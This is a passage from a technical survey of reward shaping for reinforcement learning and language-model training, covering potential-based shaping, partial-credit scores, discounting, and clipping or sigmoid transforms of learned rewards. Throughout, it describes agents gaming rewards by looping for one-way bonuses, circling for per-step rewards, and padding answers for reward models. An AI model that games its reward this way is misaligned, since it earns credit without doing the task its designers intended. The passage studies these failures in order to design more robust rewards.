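F = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

The sum still cancels because the number added on arriving at a state is subtracted on leaving it. The potential must still be bounded and must equal zero at the end of an attempt.

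Bahrpeyma notes that this pairing can break when an algorithm stores past steps and trains on them again. If the program updates a stored step's arrival potential but not its departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both makes the shaping reward valid again. However, the algorithm is then training on a series of different shaped problems, and the theorem doesn't establish how well it will learn as they change.

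In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with a reward only when the object is in its goal position. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, compares pairs of camera images and chooses the one closer to the goal. A second model learns a score from these choices. A sigmoid curve maps the score to between 0 and 1, and multiplying the result by 0.9 gives a potential that stays below the goal reward of 1. A step that reached the goal and ended the attempt would therefore still earn at least 0.1.

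On the five main tasks, agents with potential-based shaping learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. Müller and Kudenko also tested adding a learned score directly to the task reward, which helped about as much on two of these tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. On two further tasks, the vision-language model's choices were no better than chance. Potential-based shaping still helped slightly on those two, and returns didn't fall below those of the unshaped agent.

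Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. When more than half the labels were wrong, the agents tended to do worse than the unshaped agent early on. But they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong, and eventually overtook the unshaped agent. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading signal may have made the arm explore more. The results fit the theory well, although the unshaped agent was a weak baseline because it sometimes never found the goal.

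Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a similar system that uses text. A language model divides a task into subgoals and estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The program clamps any score outside this range, and the potential is the score times a constant. In a world with three states, they tried four potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward. The best policy was the same each time. They have yet to show that the scores help an agent learn. They switched shaping off in their training runs because using the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

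Their guarantee also has a gap at steps that complete a subgoal. At such a step, their formula adds the new state's potential for the old subgoal, but the next step subtracts that state's potential for the new subgoal. If those potentials are 1 and 0, nothing cancels the reward for completing the subgoal, and an agent could gain by completing more subgoals than the task needs. Clamping limits the size of each such reward but doesn't remove it. Using the new subgoal's potential in the step that completes the old one would restore the cancellation.

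### How learning can change when the optimum does not

The theorem concerns the discounted return of a whole attempt. Algorithms such as PPO learn from individual steps and short stretches, and often rescale the rewards as well. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters. They split the shaping reward into two parts:

F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

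The part in brackets is progress. The agent receives the other term at every step, even if it stays where it is. This term is positive when the potential is negative, because γ − 1 is also negative.

Negative potentials are common because minus the distance to the goal is an obvious choice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled theirs to be −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ at 0.99. An agent that stands still at the start then earns a shaping reward of 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the limit of 324 steps. With discounting, the total is about 0.96, slightly less than the 1 that shaping adds to any attempt that reaches the goal. So waiting is never the best policy, though it can look attractive if the rewards are summed without discounting.

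A proposal for language models has the same property. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest using a prediction of how much text remains as a potential, which is close to −1 when a lot remains and 0 at the end. If the predictions were always right, the shaping reward would be 1 − γ for every token, so a method that added these rewards up without discounting would favour longer answers. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used the potential to train a policy.

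A negative potential can also reward the agent for entering a deadly state. Every ending has a potential of zero, so a step from state s into lava earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive. If the potential is the negative straight-line distance to the goal, that step earns 0.5 from halfway there, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole attempt, shaping adds 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so it gives dying no overall advantage. But an agent that has rarely seen the goal has little experience of what it loses by dying.

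The experiments used small grids with a single opening in a wall or a line of lava, and PPO agents that saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares around them. One potential used straight-line distance and another used the shortest path around obstacles. A third kind of shaping, like the bicycle reward, rewarded reductions in straight-line distance but did not penalise increases. Each combination had ten runs. The table gives the average success rate during training, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets.

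| Obstacle | View | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Lava | 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not run |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Wall | 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not run |

All 20 agents with the one-way bonus failed, and nearly all their attempts ended in loops. A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating it indefinitely yields up to about 2.0 in discounted reward, about as much as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances, and the only difference was that the agent lost the reward again when it retreated.

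On the lava grids, the shortest-path potential clearly helped. Agents trained on the task reward alone usually failed because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential often points into the lava and had no detectable benefit. On the wall grid with the smaller view, it reliably slowed learning, even though it left the best policy unchanged.

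Shaping also increased deaths early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of attempts in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% for the shortest-path potential and 53.3% for the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase because both potentials reward entering lava. That reward can't be the whole explanation, because the straight-line potential increased deaths much more than the shortest-path one, probably by leading agents to the lava in the first place. Lowering the potential of squares next to lava didn't help, and by the same arithmetic it further increases the reward for the final step into the lava.

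The three shortest-path runs that never learned on the wall grid are harder to explain. These agents went round in loops until time ran out, collecting about 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with the 2.1 they would have got by reaching the goal. The per-step term seemed the likely cause, so the researchers added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings, which turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so the per-step term can't be the only cause. Two possible explanations, both still untested, are that the agents struggled to estimate values that depended on parts of the grid they couldn't see, or that rescaling the rewards interfered with learning.

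In an older robotics study, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping a set body height and moving its legs symmetrically. They compared giving these rewards directly at every step with using them as potentials. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping formula while keeping 0.99 for the task. This removes the per-step term and leaves only the progress part. However, the strict guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged no longer holds, because the result equals exact potential-based shaping plus one hundredth of the direct reward at each step.

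The potentials made learning only slightly faster, in contrast to the large gains on the lava grids, where the main difficulty was finding the way. They did make learning more consistent, with a variance in final reward across ten runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth of its normal value to ten times as much. The potential-based version was much less sensitive to the weights, whereas large direct rewards led the robot to perfect its posture at the expense of running. At normal weights, direct shaping held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' chosen 0.60 metres. With the potentials, the robot ran with its body at 0.639 metres and earned a higher reward for the running task itself.

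## How large can a shaping reward be before it outranks success?

With a final potential of zero, groups in which every attempt fails would again give no learning signal. Ma and colleagues therefore let an attempt keep credit for the progress it ends with. Hu and colleagues do the same, and acknowledge that this deliberately changes the objective.

Adding final progress to the score makes a large difference on long tasks. In the 24 data-cleaning groups where every attempt earned a terminal reward of 0, the attempts had stopped at six levels of progress: 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 and 1. With final progress in the score, all 24 groups provided a learning signal. But agents now earn something for unfinished work, so the designer has to make sure that it never earns more than finished work.

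### Why every success outscores every failure

Let R be the terminal reward, 1 or 0, and let Φ be the progress in the final state, between 0 and 1. The score of an attempt is

score = R + λΦ(final state)

Suppose that Φ equals 1 whenever an attempt succeeds. Then

every success earns 1 + λ

every failure earns at most 0 + λ × 1 = λ

The difference is at least 1. If the starting state already has some progress, every attempt's reward falls by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

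The weight λ does not affect this result. Even at λ = 100, a success receives 101 and a failure at most 100, because every success gets full progress credit and no failure can get more. This depends on Φ being 1 for every success. Ma and colleagues ensure this by measuring progress only with checks that the final test also requires. Hu and colleagues write the progress scorer and the final verifier as separate programs, and require Φ to reach 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the work.

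A learned progress estimate does not guarantee this. If it assigns one success a Φ of 0.2 and one failure a Φ of 1, the failure earns more reward whenever λ is above 1.25. The designer can still keep every success ranked above every failure by setting λ below 1, since every success then earns at least 1 and every failure earns less than 1.

In the alarm task, with a weight of 0.5, attempt A scores 0, attempt B scores 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333 and attempt C scores 1.5. Standardising these scores within the group, using the sample standard deviation, gives advantages of −0.776 for A, −0.353 for B and +1.129 for C. The terminal reward alone would give A and B −0.577 each. Because the group contains a success, training still discourages B, but less strongly than it discourages A. In a group containing only A and B, B would get a positive advantage.

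A failed attempt can earn the full λ. With Hu and colleagues' λ of 0.25, the data-cleaning attempt that built the whole database but never submitted it earned 0.25, while submitting the same work would have earned 1.25.

### When expected scores reverse

Training raises a policy's average score, and the ranking of individual attempts doesn't settle the ranking of averages. Suppose an agent can choose between two ways of finishing a task, with λ = 0.25. The cautious way succeeds 40% of the time, and its failures are almost complete. The bold way succeeds 50% of the time, and its failures leave nothing behind. Treating "almost complete" as a progress of 1, the expected scores are

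cautious: 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.65

bold: 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.625

Training on this score favours the cautious way, although it succeeds less often. That may suit a user who can finish a nearly complete database by hand, but probably not one who needs a working program by the deadline.

Hu and colleagues derive a limit on how far this can go. Let two policies succeed with probabilities p₁ < p₂. The first policy gains the most from shaping when all its failures have a progress of 1 and all the second policy's failures have a progress of 0. Its expected score is then p₁(1 + λ) + (1 − p₁)λ, compared with p₂(1 + λ) for the second. The less successful policy can therefore come out ahead only if

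p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is never more than λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 at λ = 0.25. The table applies the formula to several weights. Each entry is the lead in success rate, in percentage points, that the better policy needs for its score to be guaranteed higher.

| Weight λ | Worse policy succeeds 0% of the time | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
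| 0.5 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

Shaping can distort the ranking of policies most when success is rare, which is also when designers most need it. At λ = 0.25, a policy that almost finishes every attempt can outscore one that completes the task in nearly a fifth of its attempts. The possible distortion shrinks towards zero as success rates rise. These are worst cases, and in practice policies that succeed more often may well also make more progress when they fail.

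Ma and colleagues prove two propositions about their score. The first is the ranking guarantee, with its margin of at least 1. The second is that if some policy can complete the task with probability 1, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed. This is because no policy can average more than 1 for the terminal reward or more than λ for progress, and only policies that always succeed reach both limits.

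The second proposition fails if no policy can succeed with certainty, for example because a website sometimes goes down. The expected score is the probability of success plus λ times the average progress, so the best policy may accept a lower probability of success in exchange for more progress. At λ = 0.5, an extra ten percentage points of average progress are worth five points of success rate. Ma and colleagues consider this trade-off the purpose of partial credit. The trade-off doesn't affect the best policies on their training tasks, because these run in a deterministic simulation of everyday apps and come with reference solutions. However, the proposition describes the best possible policy, and a model in the middle of training is usually far from certain success. Hu and colleagues' bound still applies to such a model.

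Sometimes a designer can calculate a safe weight directly. For the agent that can stop after 0.8 of its route or try the risky jump, stopping is worth 0.8λ and jumping is worth 0.3(1 + λ), so jumping scores higher when λ is below 0.6.

*IncentRL* (2026) gives a more general condition, for a penalty of at most C at every step with weight β. With a discount factor γ below 1, the penalties in an attempt add up to at most βC/(1 − γ), so the best policy under the penalised reward can lose at most that much of the original return. If the best action in every state leads every alternative by more than that amount, the best policy doesn't change. This can require a tiny weight. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and a smallest lead of 0.05, β has to be below 0.0005. The paper acknowledges that the condition is not a practical guarantee unless the designer knows the lead and the size of the penalty, and a designer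 who knew the smallest lead in every state would already know a great deal about the solution.

### Limits per step and limits per attempt

Small shaping rewards at each step can add up to more than the reward for success. At 0.02 per step, 50 steps earn as much as a terminal reward of 1. If an attempt can last T steps and nothing else limits the total shaping reward, each step has to earn less than 1/T for a failed attempt to always earn less than a success worth 1.

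In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in reward functions written by a language model. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. One generated function added 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. The task was learnable, since agents with a hand-written shaping reward succeeded in every attempt measured at the end of training.

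The researchers' software prompts the language model to revise the reward function when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. This rule is a rough warning sign and can misfire. In a three-run test on another grid task, removing it raised the average success rate from 71% to 100%, perhaps because it had been triggering revisions of rewards that already worked. The rule also acts only after the agent has trained on the bad reward for some time.

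One remedy is to reward each milestone only once. Wang and colleagues make this possible by giving their reward functions a memory that lasts for the whole attempt. They point out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate through repetition but can still make the agent prefer one route over another.

Rewarding changes in progress limits the total shaping reward without any memory, provided that losing progress subtracts as much reward as gaining it added. If the designer rounds negative changes up to zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration, the bicycle problem returns. An agent that switches the Gym alarm off ten times, turning it back on in between, then earns about 1.67 without touching the other alarms, which is more than the 1.5 that attempt C gets for completing the task.

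A designer can also cap the total shaping reward for a whole attempt. *My FAULT* (2026) subtracts penalties from a model's reward based on the model's diagnosis of its own mistakes. The total penalty can't exceed a fraction η of the difference between the rewards for success and failure. With rewards of 1 and 0 and η = 0.3, the worst success earns 0.7 and the best failure earns 0. Spreading the penalty across the steps doesn't change its total, so a longer attempt can't exceed the limit. But two attempts that reach the limit receive the same penalty, even if one contained more mistakes. The paper's proof covers only this part of the reward, not the other terms the method adds.

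*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to software agents that compare their own attempts. Each attempt earns an extra reward based on how it ranks against others with the same outcome. The method ignores small differences, centres the remaining scores and limits their size so that every attempt that passes the tests scores above every attempt that fails. If the extra reward lies between −a and +a, the worst success earns 1 − a and the best failure earns a, so a must be below 0.5. Groups in which every attempt fails regain a training signal, but it comes from the model's own judgement and could favour failures that only look good.

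The strictest limit on the shaping reward for a failed attempt is zero. *What Broke & Why* describes a gate that multiplies all the step rewards by the terminal reward, so an agent that fills in a form but never submits it earns nothing. The gate keeps successes ranked above failures at any positive weight, but groups in which every attempt fails again provide no learning signal. The guide therefore recommends it only for models that already succeed some of the time. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts the immediate rewards only once a higher-level reward reaches a chosen threshold. A threshold below full success would let some failures keep their step rewards, so the designer would have to check again that successes outrank them. A gate also doesn't stop successful attempts from collecting extra rewards. If each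 step earns a bonus, an agent that takes unnecessary steps before submitting the form still earns more than one that submits it promptly.

### How discounting weakens the anchor

The comparisons so far have ignored discounting, which reduces the value of a later success. With γ = 0.95, a terminal reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, at the start, while a bonus on the first step keeps its full value. To guarantee that this success outscores a failure, the designer would have to keep the failure's total bonus below 0.006. At γ = 0.99, the limit would be about 0.37.

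In the alarm task, a failed attempt can have a higher discounted return than a successful one. Attempt B fails, but it passes its two checks on its second and third turns, so its return discounted to the first turn is 0.167 × 0.95 + 0.167 × 0.95², or about 0.309. Suppose another attempt spends 31 turns looking around and then fixes all three alarms on turn 32. Its reward of 1.5 is discounted to 1.5 × 0.95³¹, or about 0.306. The training tasks allowed up to 50 turns, so a success this slow was possible.

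Ma and colleagues call the effect of discounting a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing reduces the credit of earlier turns by 1 − γ times the value of the rewards still to come, or 5% at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn was idle or a sensible check before an irreversible action.

They measured this in groups where every attempt succeeded. With γ at 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of them, depending on model size. When they recalculated credit for the same attempts with γ at 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%. Their final method doesn't discount, and they report that discounting lowered success rates mainly on the medium and hard tasks. A designer who wants shorter attempts could instead subtract a small penalty per turn with a fixed total, so its effect on the ranking would be easy to calculate.

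### Taking back the bonus after a success

The guarantee for R + λΦ assumes that every success has the same progress. This holds when the progress checks are part of the task, but many useful hints are not. An agent told to put a red ball next to a blue box has to go to the ball first, so a bonus for getting there would help. Visiting a green key doesn't help, but an agent that visited every object before finishing might collect more bonuses than one that went straight to the ball.

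*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) solves this problem by cancelling the bonuses when an attempt succeeds. Its agents follow written instructions in a grid world. One learned model detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, such as "go to the red ball". A second model learns from the common features of successful attempts which simple instructions are relevant to the full task. The agent gets a bonus λ for completing a relevant instruction, at most once per instruction and once per step.

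If the attempt succeeds at step N, the program changes the final reward to

r′ = r − Σ λγ^(t − N)

where the sum covers every step t that earned a bonus. The power of γ is there because early bonuses have lost less value to discounting than the final reward has. After the subtraction, the discounted return of a success is exactly what it would have been without shaping, and detours earn nothing extra.

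Failed attempts keep their bonuses. If the program cancelled those as well, the hints would do much less to speed up learning. Mirchandani and colleagues instead make the bonuses small enough that no failure can catch up with a success. If there are n simple instructions, a failed attempt can earn at most nλ. The latest possible success, at the time limit H, has a discounted return of γ^H r_H, where r_H is the reward for finishing at that moment. The bonus is therefore safe if

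λ < γ^H r_H / n

The limit on λ also ensures that an agent does better by finishing than by stopping just short of the goal. The agent has to give back its collected bonuses when it succeeds. Ignoring discounting, if the bonuses totalled 1.2 and the reward for success were 1, the agent would do better by stopping short. The proof compares the two choices from any point in the attempt and shows that, under the limit, the reward for finishing is always greater than the bonuses the agent would give back.

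The worst-case limit can be very small. In one of the tasks, H was 128, n was 36 and γ was 0.99. The reward for success ranged from 20 down to 2, depending on how quickly the agent finished. The formula gives a limit of about 0.015 per bonus. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to relax this limit. If a designer knows that the best policy finishes within 40 steps and that only six simple instructions apply, the limit rises to about 1.6. But the relaxed limit only protects successes as quick as the best policy's. An agent early in training that finishes at step 128 has a discounted return of about 0.55, while a failure with several bonuses could earn much more.

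Cancelling the bonus on success also narrows the gap between success and failure. Without discounting, if success is worth 1 and a failure can keep bonuses worth b, the gap can be as small as 1 − b, whereas R + λΦ always leaves a gap of at least 1. Here too, a policy that succeeds less often can have a higher expected score. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time and earns 0.25 from each failure averages 0.55, while one that succeeds 50% of the time and earns nothing from failures averages 0.5. ELLA's proof rules out this case by assuming that the agent can solve the task with certainty from its current state.

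Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with PPO alone and with an earlier method for shaping from language, using three runs per method on each of six tasks. ELLA learned faster on tasks where the agent had to move one object next to another or find the right key before opening a door. It made no difference when the simple instructions were nearly as hard as the full task, and helped only slightly when there were more than a million possible instructions. Cutting the training examples for the model that recognises completed instructions from 15,000 to 2,000 per simple task did no harm, but with only 100, the model's accuracy fell to 66% and the agent failed to learn properly. Capping the shaping reward can limit the reward for false detections without making them useful.

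### When failures earned half the reward

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, found an unanchored progress reward in their own training system. The project, published in October 2026, trains a language model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, an attempt earned

P / D

where P is the number of checks it passed and D is a fixed number for that family of tasks, usually the 90th percentile of the number of checks in earlier attempts. Success added no separate bonus, and the score had no upper limit. In a family with D = 20, an attempt that passed 24 of 25 checks and failed the task would earn 1.2. A success on a smaller task with 10 checks would earn 0.5.

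The researchers audited 4,352 attempts, of which 3,104 had failed. The failures received 50.09% of all the reward. Of these, 158 scored at least 1, and 48 attempts had passed every check that ran but failed the final test of success. The new reward is

S + P / (P + D′)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and D′ is an adjusted version of D. The second term rises with every passed check but never reaches 1. With D′ = 10, ten passed checks earn 0.5, thirty earn 0.75 and ninety earn 0.9. Every failure therefore scores below 1 and every success scores at least 1. If the program can't read the report on the individual checks, the attempt simply earns S.

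The researchers doubled D′, which reduced partial credit, for eight families in which failures had been scoring highly. They cut it to a quarter for nine families with long attempts and low rewards, where a little more credit might help the model learn. They then kept these values fixed so that the reward for a given result wouldn't change from one batch to the next.

Rescoring the same 4,352 attempts gave these results:

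| | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average for a success | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| Average for a failure | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Failures' share of all reward | 50.09% | 28.72% |
| Failures scoring at least 1 | 158 | 0 |

The average also fell from 0.47 to 0.22 for 748 failures in which the model had declared the task complete within ten turns.

The failures' share of the reward is a rough measure of harm because it depends on how many attempts fail. If the same attempts were scored with R + 0.25Φ, and failures were half complete on average, failures would still account for about 20% of the reward, even though every success would outscore every failure. The 158 high-scoring failures are better evidence of a problem because they received about as much reward as a typical success, or more.

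The new ranking has no fixed margin between success and failure. With D′ = 10, a failure with ninety passed checks earns 0.9, while a success without a readable report earns 1. A success and a failure in the same family differ by exactly 1 if they have the same number of passed checks and both have readable reports. Yang and colleagues also note that maximising the reward is not equivalent to maximising the probability of success. Successes earned about 0.50 for progress on average, so the possible reversals are roughly those of a weight of 0.5, under which a policy can score higher than another despite a success rate up to 33 percentage points lower.

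The audit measures how the two formulas divide up reward, but not how much the new one would improve a trained model. In the second stage of training, the model with the new reward did better than a branch that kept the old one on three of four sets of terminal tasks, and was 0.19 percentage points behind on the fourth. The researchers say they still need matched training runs to separate the effect of the reward from that of their other changes.

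## What do clipping and saturation do to a learned reward?

Clipping became common in reinforcement learning as a way to keep training stable. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a program that learned seven video games from the screen image, using the same training settings for each. Training replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. A 2015 version clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1, which has the same effect when a game awards points in whole numbers.

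The games' own scores differ enormously, with highest possible scores ranging from 10 for Surround to 89 million for Video Pinball (*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, 2023). A network that predicts future reward learns from its errors, and larger rewards produce larger errors. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. Without clipping, typical update sizes varied by a factor of more than a million across nearly all of 57 games, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced that factor to just under ten thousand.

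Clipping also changed the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, far more than a pellet, but clipping reduced both rewards to 1. The agent therefore learned to score often, even if each score was small. Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method that continually rescales the network's targets but leaves a ghost worth more than a pellet. The new agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the agent did worse with the true rewards. It rushed to shoot a mothership and reach the next level, whereas the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and earned more points in the long run. The agent without clipping did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games.

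*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that an agent trained with clipping can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. In Atari, clipping discards accurate information, because the score is what the designer wants to maximise. But a learned reward model's highest scores are often its least reliable, so ignoring the differences between them may do little harm.

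### Why the effect of a cap depends on the KL penalty

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy writes answer y, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the training objective. For any policy π,

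average reward − β × KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* gives the highest value.

If every reward lies between 0 and B, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(B/β). Z is an average of such numbers, so it is at least 1. Therefore

π\*(y) / π₀(y) ≤ e^(B/β)

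With B = 1, training can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy if β = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely if β = 0.1. Multiplying both the rewards and β by ten changes nothing, so how tight a cap of 1 is depends on β.

Suppose the reference policy writes a useless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives that answer the maximum score of 1 and every other answer 0. At β = 1, the best policy writes the useless answer about once in 3,700 attempts. At β = 0.1, it does so 69% of the time. But if the other answers all score 0.9, the useless answer scores only 0.1 higher, so even at β = 0.1 it becomes just 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. A cap on the reward therefore protects best when ordinary good answers score close to the cap.

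A tight cap can also prevent useful changes to the policy. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the user prefers the neutral reply and its reward is higher by 1, the best policy at β = 1 gives that reply only 23% of the time. If its reward is higher by 3, this rises to 69%.

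One experiment tested caps on a language model with 8 billion parameters, without training it. A reward model scored the most likely candidates for each next token, and the program chose the token with the highest value of log π₀ + r/β, where π₀ is the original model's probability for the token and r is the reward model's score. At 1/β = 0.5, reward hacking did not appear even without a cap. At higher settings of 1/β, the uncapped method earned higher rewards, but GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the original model's less than 40% of the time. Capping each token's score at 2 or 5 lowered the reward but improved GPT-4's ratings at these higher settings. With the cap at 2, reward hacking did not appear even at the highest setting tested, 1/β = 2.

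The cap in this experiment applies to each token, so the divergence it allows can add up over an answer. The best policy's KL divergence is at most B/β when the whole answer gets a single reward, but it can reach up to T × B/β when the reward steers every token in an answer of T tokens.

### Ceilings, log-sigmoids and centred sigmoids

Clipping gives every answer that scores above the ceiling the same reward, whereas a saturating curve keeps those answers in order but shrinks the differences between their rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists rewards that are bounded, centred and subject to diminishing returns among the known remedies for reward hacking.

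The usual curves come from the way people train reward models. The training data consist of pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that y beats y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal. Let z be an answer's score minus the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The three options are then

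hard ceiling: min(z, c)

log-sigmoid: log σ(z)

centred sigmoid: σ(z)

Each cell of the table gives the reward, followed in brackets by the slope, which is how much reward one more point of score adds at that level. The ceiling is c = 3.

| Score relative to the reference, z | Hard ceiling | Log-sigmoid | Centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 (1) | −4.02 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| 0 | 0 (1) | −0.69 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.25) |
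| 2 | 2 (1) | −0.13 (0.12) | 0.88 (0.10) |
| 4 | 3 (0) | −0.02 (0.02) | 0.98 (0.02) |

The slope of the log-sigmoid is 1 − σ(z), so poor answers gain almost a full point of reward for every point of score, while very good ones gain almost nothing. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. The centred sigmoid keeps all rewards between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls off in both directions.

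Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from the formula for the best policy. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to the reference answer, and the probability of that preference is σ(z). At β = 1, their target is the original policy conditioned on the answer being good, which means multiplying π₀(y) by σ(z). Training multiplies π₀(y) by exp(reward/β), so the reward has to be log σ(z). Other values of β strengthen or weaken the preference for good answers.

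Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. A person might barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Training on raw scores at β = 1 still multiplies the policy's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by about 10. The log-sigmoid and the centred sigmoid each multiply those odds by only 1.01.

The log-sigmoid and the centred sigmoid differ for bad answers. If two answers have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 of beating the reference, the log-sigmoid multiplies the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by 10, while the centred sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. The log-sigmoid is therefore better suited to improving very poor answers. The advantage of the centred sigmoid is that a single terrible score can't produce a huge negative reward.

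Centring matters because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 7 to every score for one prompt would not change how well the scores fit the preference data. Suppose the answers to one prompt score between 6 and 8 and those to another between −1 and 1. An uncentred sigmoid separates the best and worst answers by 0.002 on the first prompt and by 0.46 on the second, although the raw gap is 2 on both. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt removes this arbitrary shift.

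In a test on helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that centring the reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. The theory predicts this, because a constant added to every answer's reward cancels out in Z. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than using the raw score.

The reference also determines where the curve bends. If it is too low, the reward saturates while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the log-sigmoid stays nearly straight and has little effect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt for helpfulness, and stock replies such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness.

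Their centred log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every distance from the starting policy, according to both a language-model judge and a larger reward model not used to train the policy. It also reduced how often the policy wrote answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, both of which the smaller reward model had encouraged. Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they could share some errors.

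### Which limits worked in training

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares eight remedies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on the scores of a model of human preferences. The paper's own method, Preference as Reward, averages the centred sigmoid over ten reference answers for each prompt. In a separate test, one reference answer worked about as well as ten.

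They first trained Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers in about 33,000 examples, then trained it with PPO for one pass through the prompts. The reward model picked the better answer in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The main results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and are adjusted for judges' tendency to favour long answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

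| Method | What it does | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | Uses the raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
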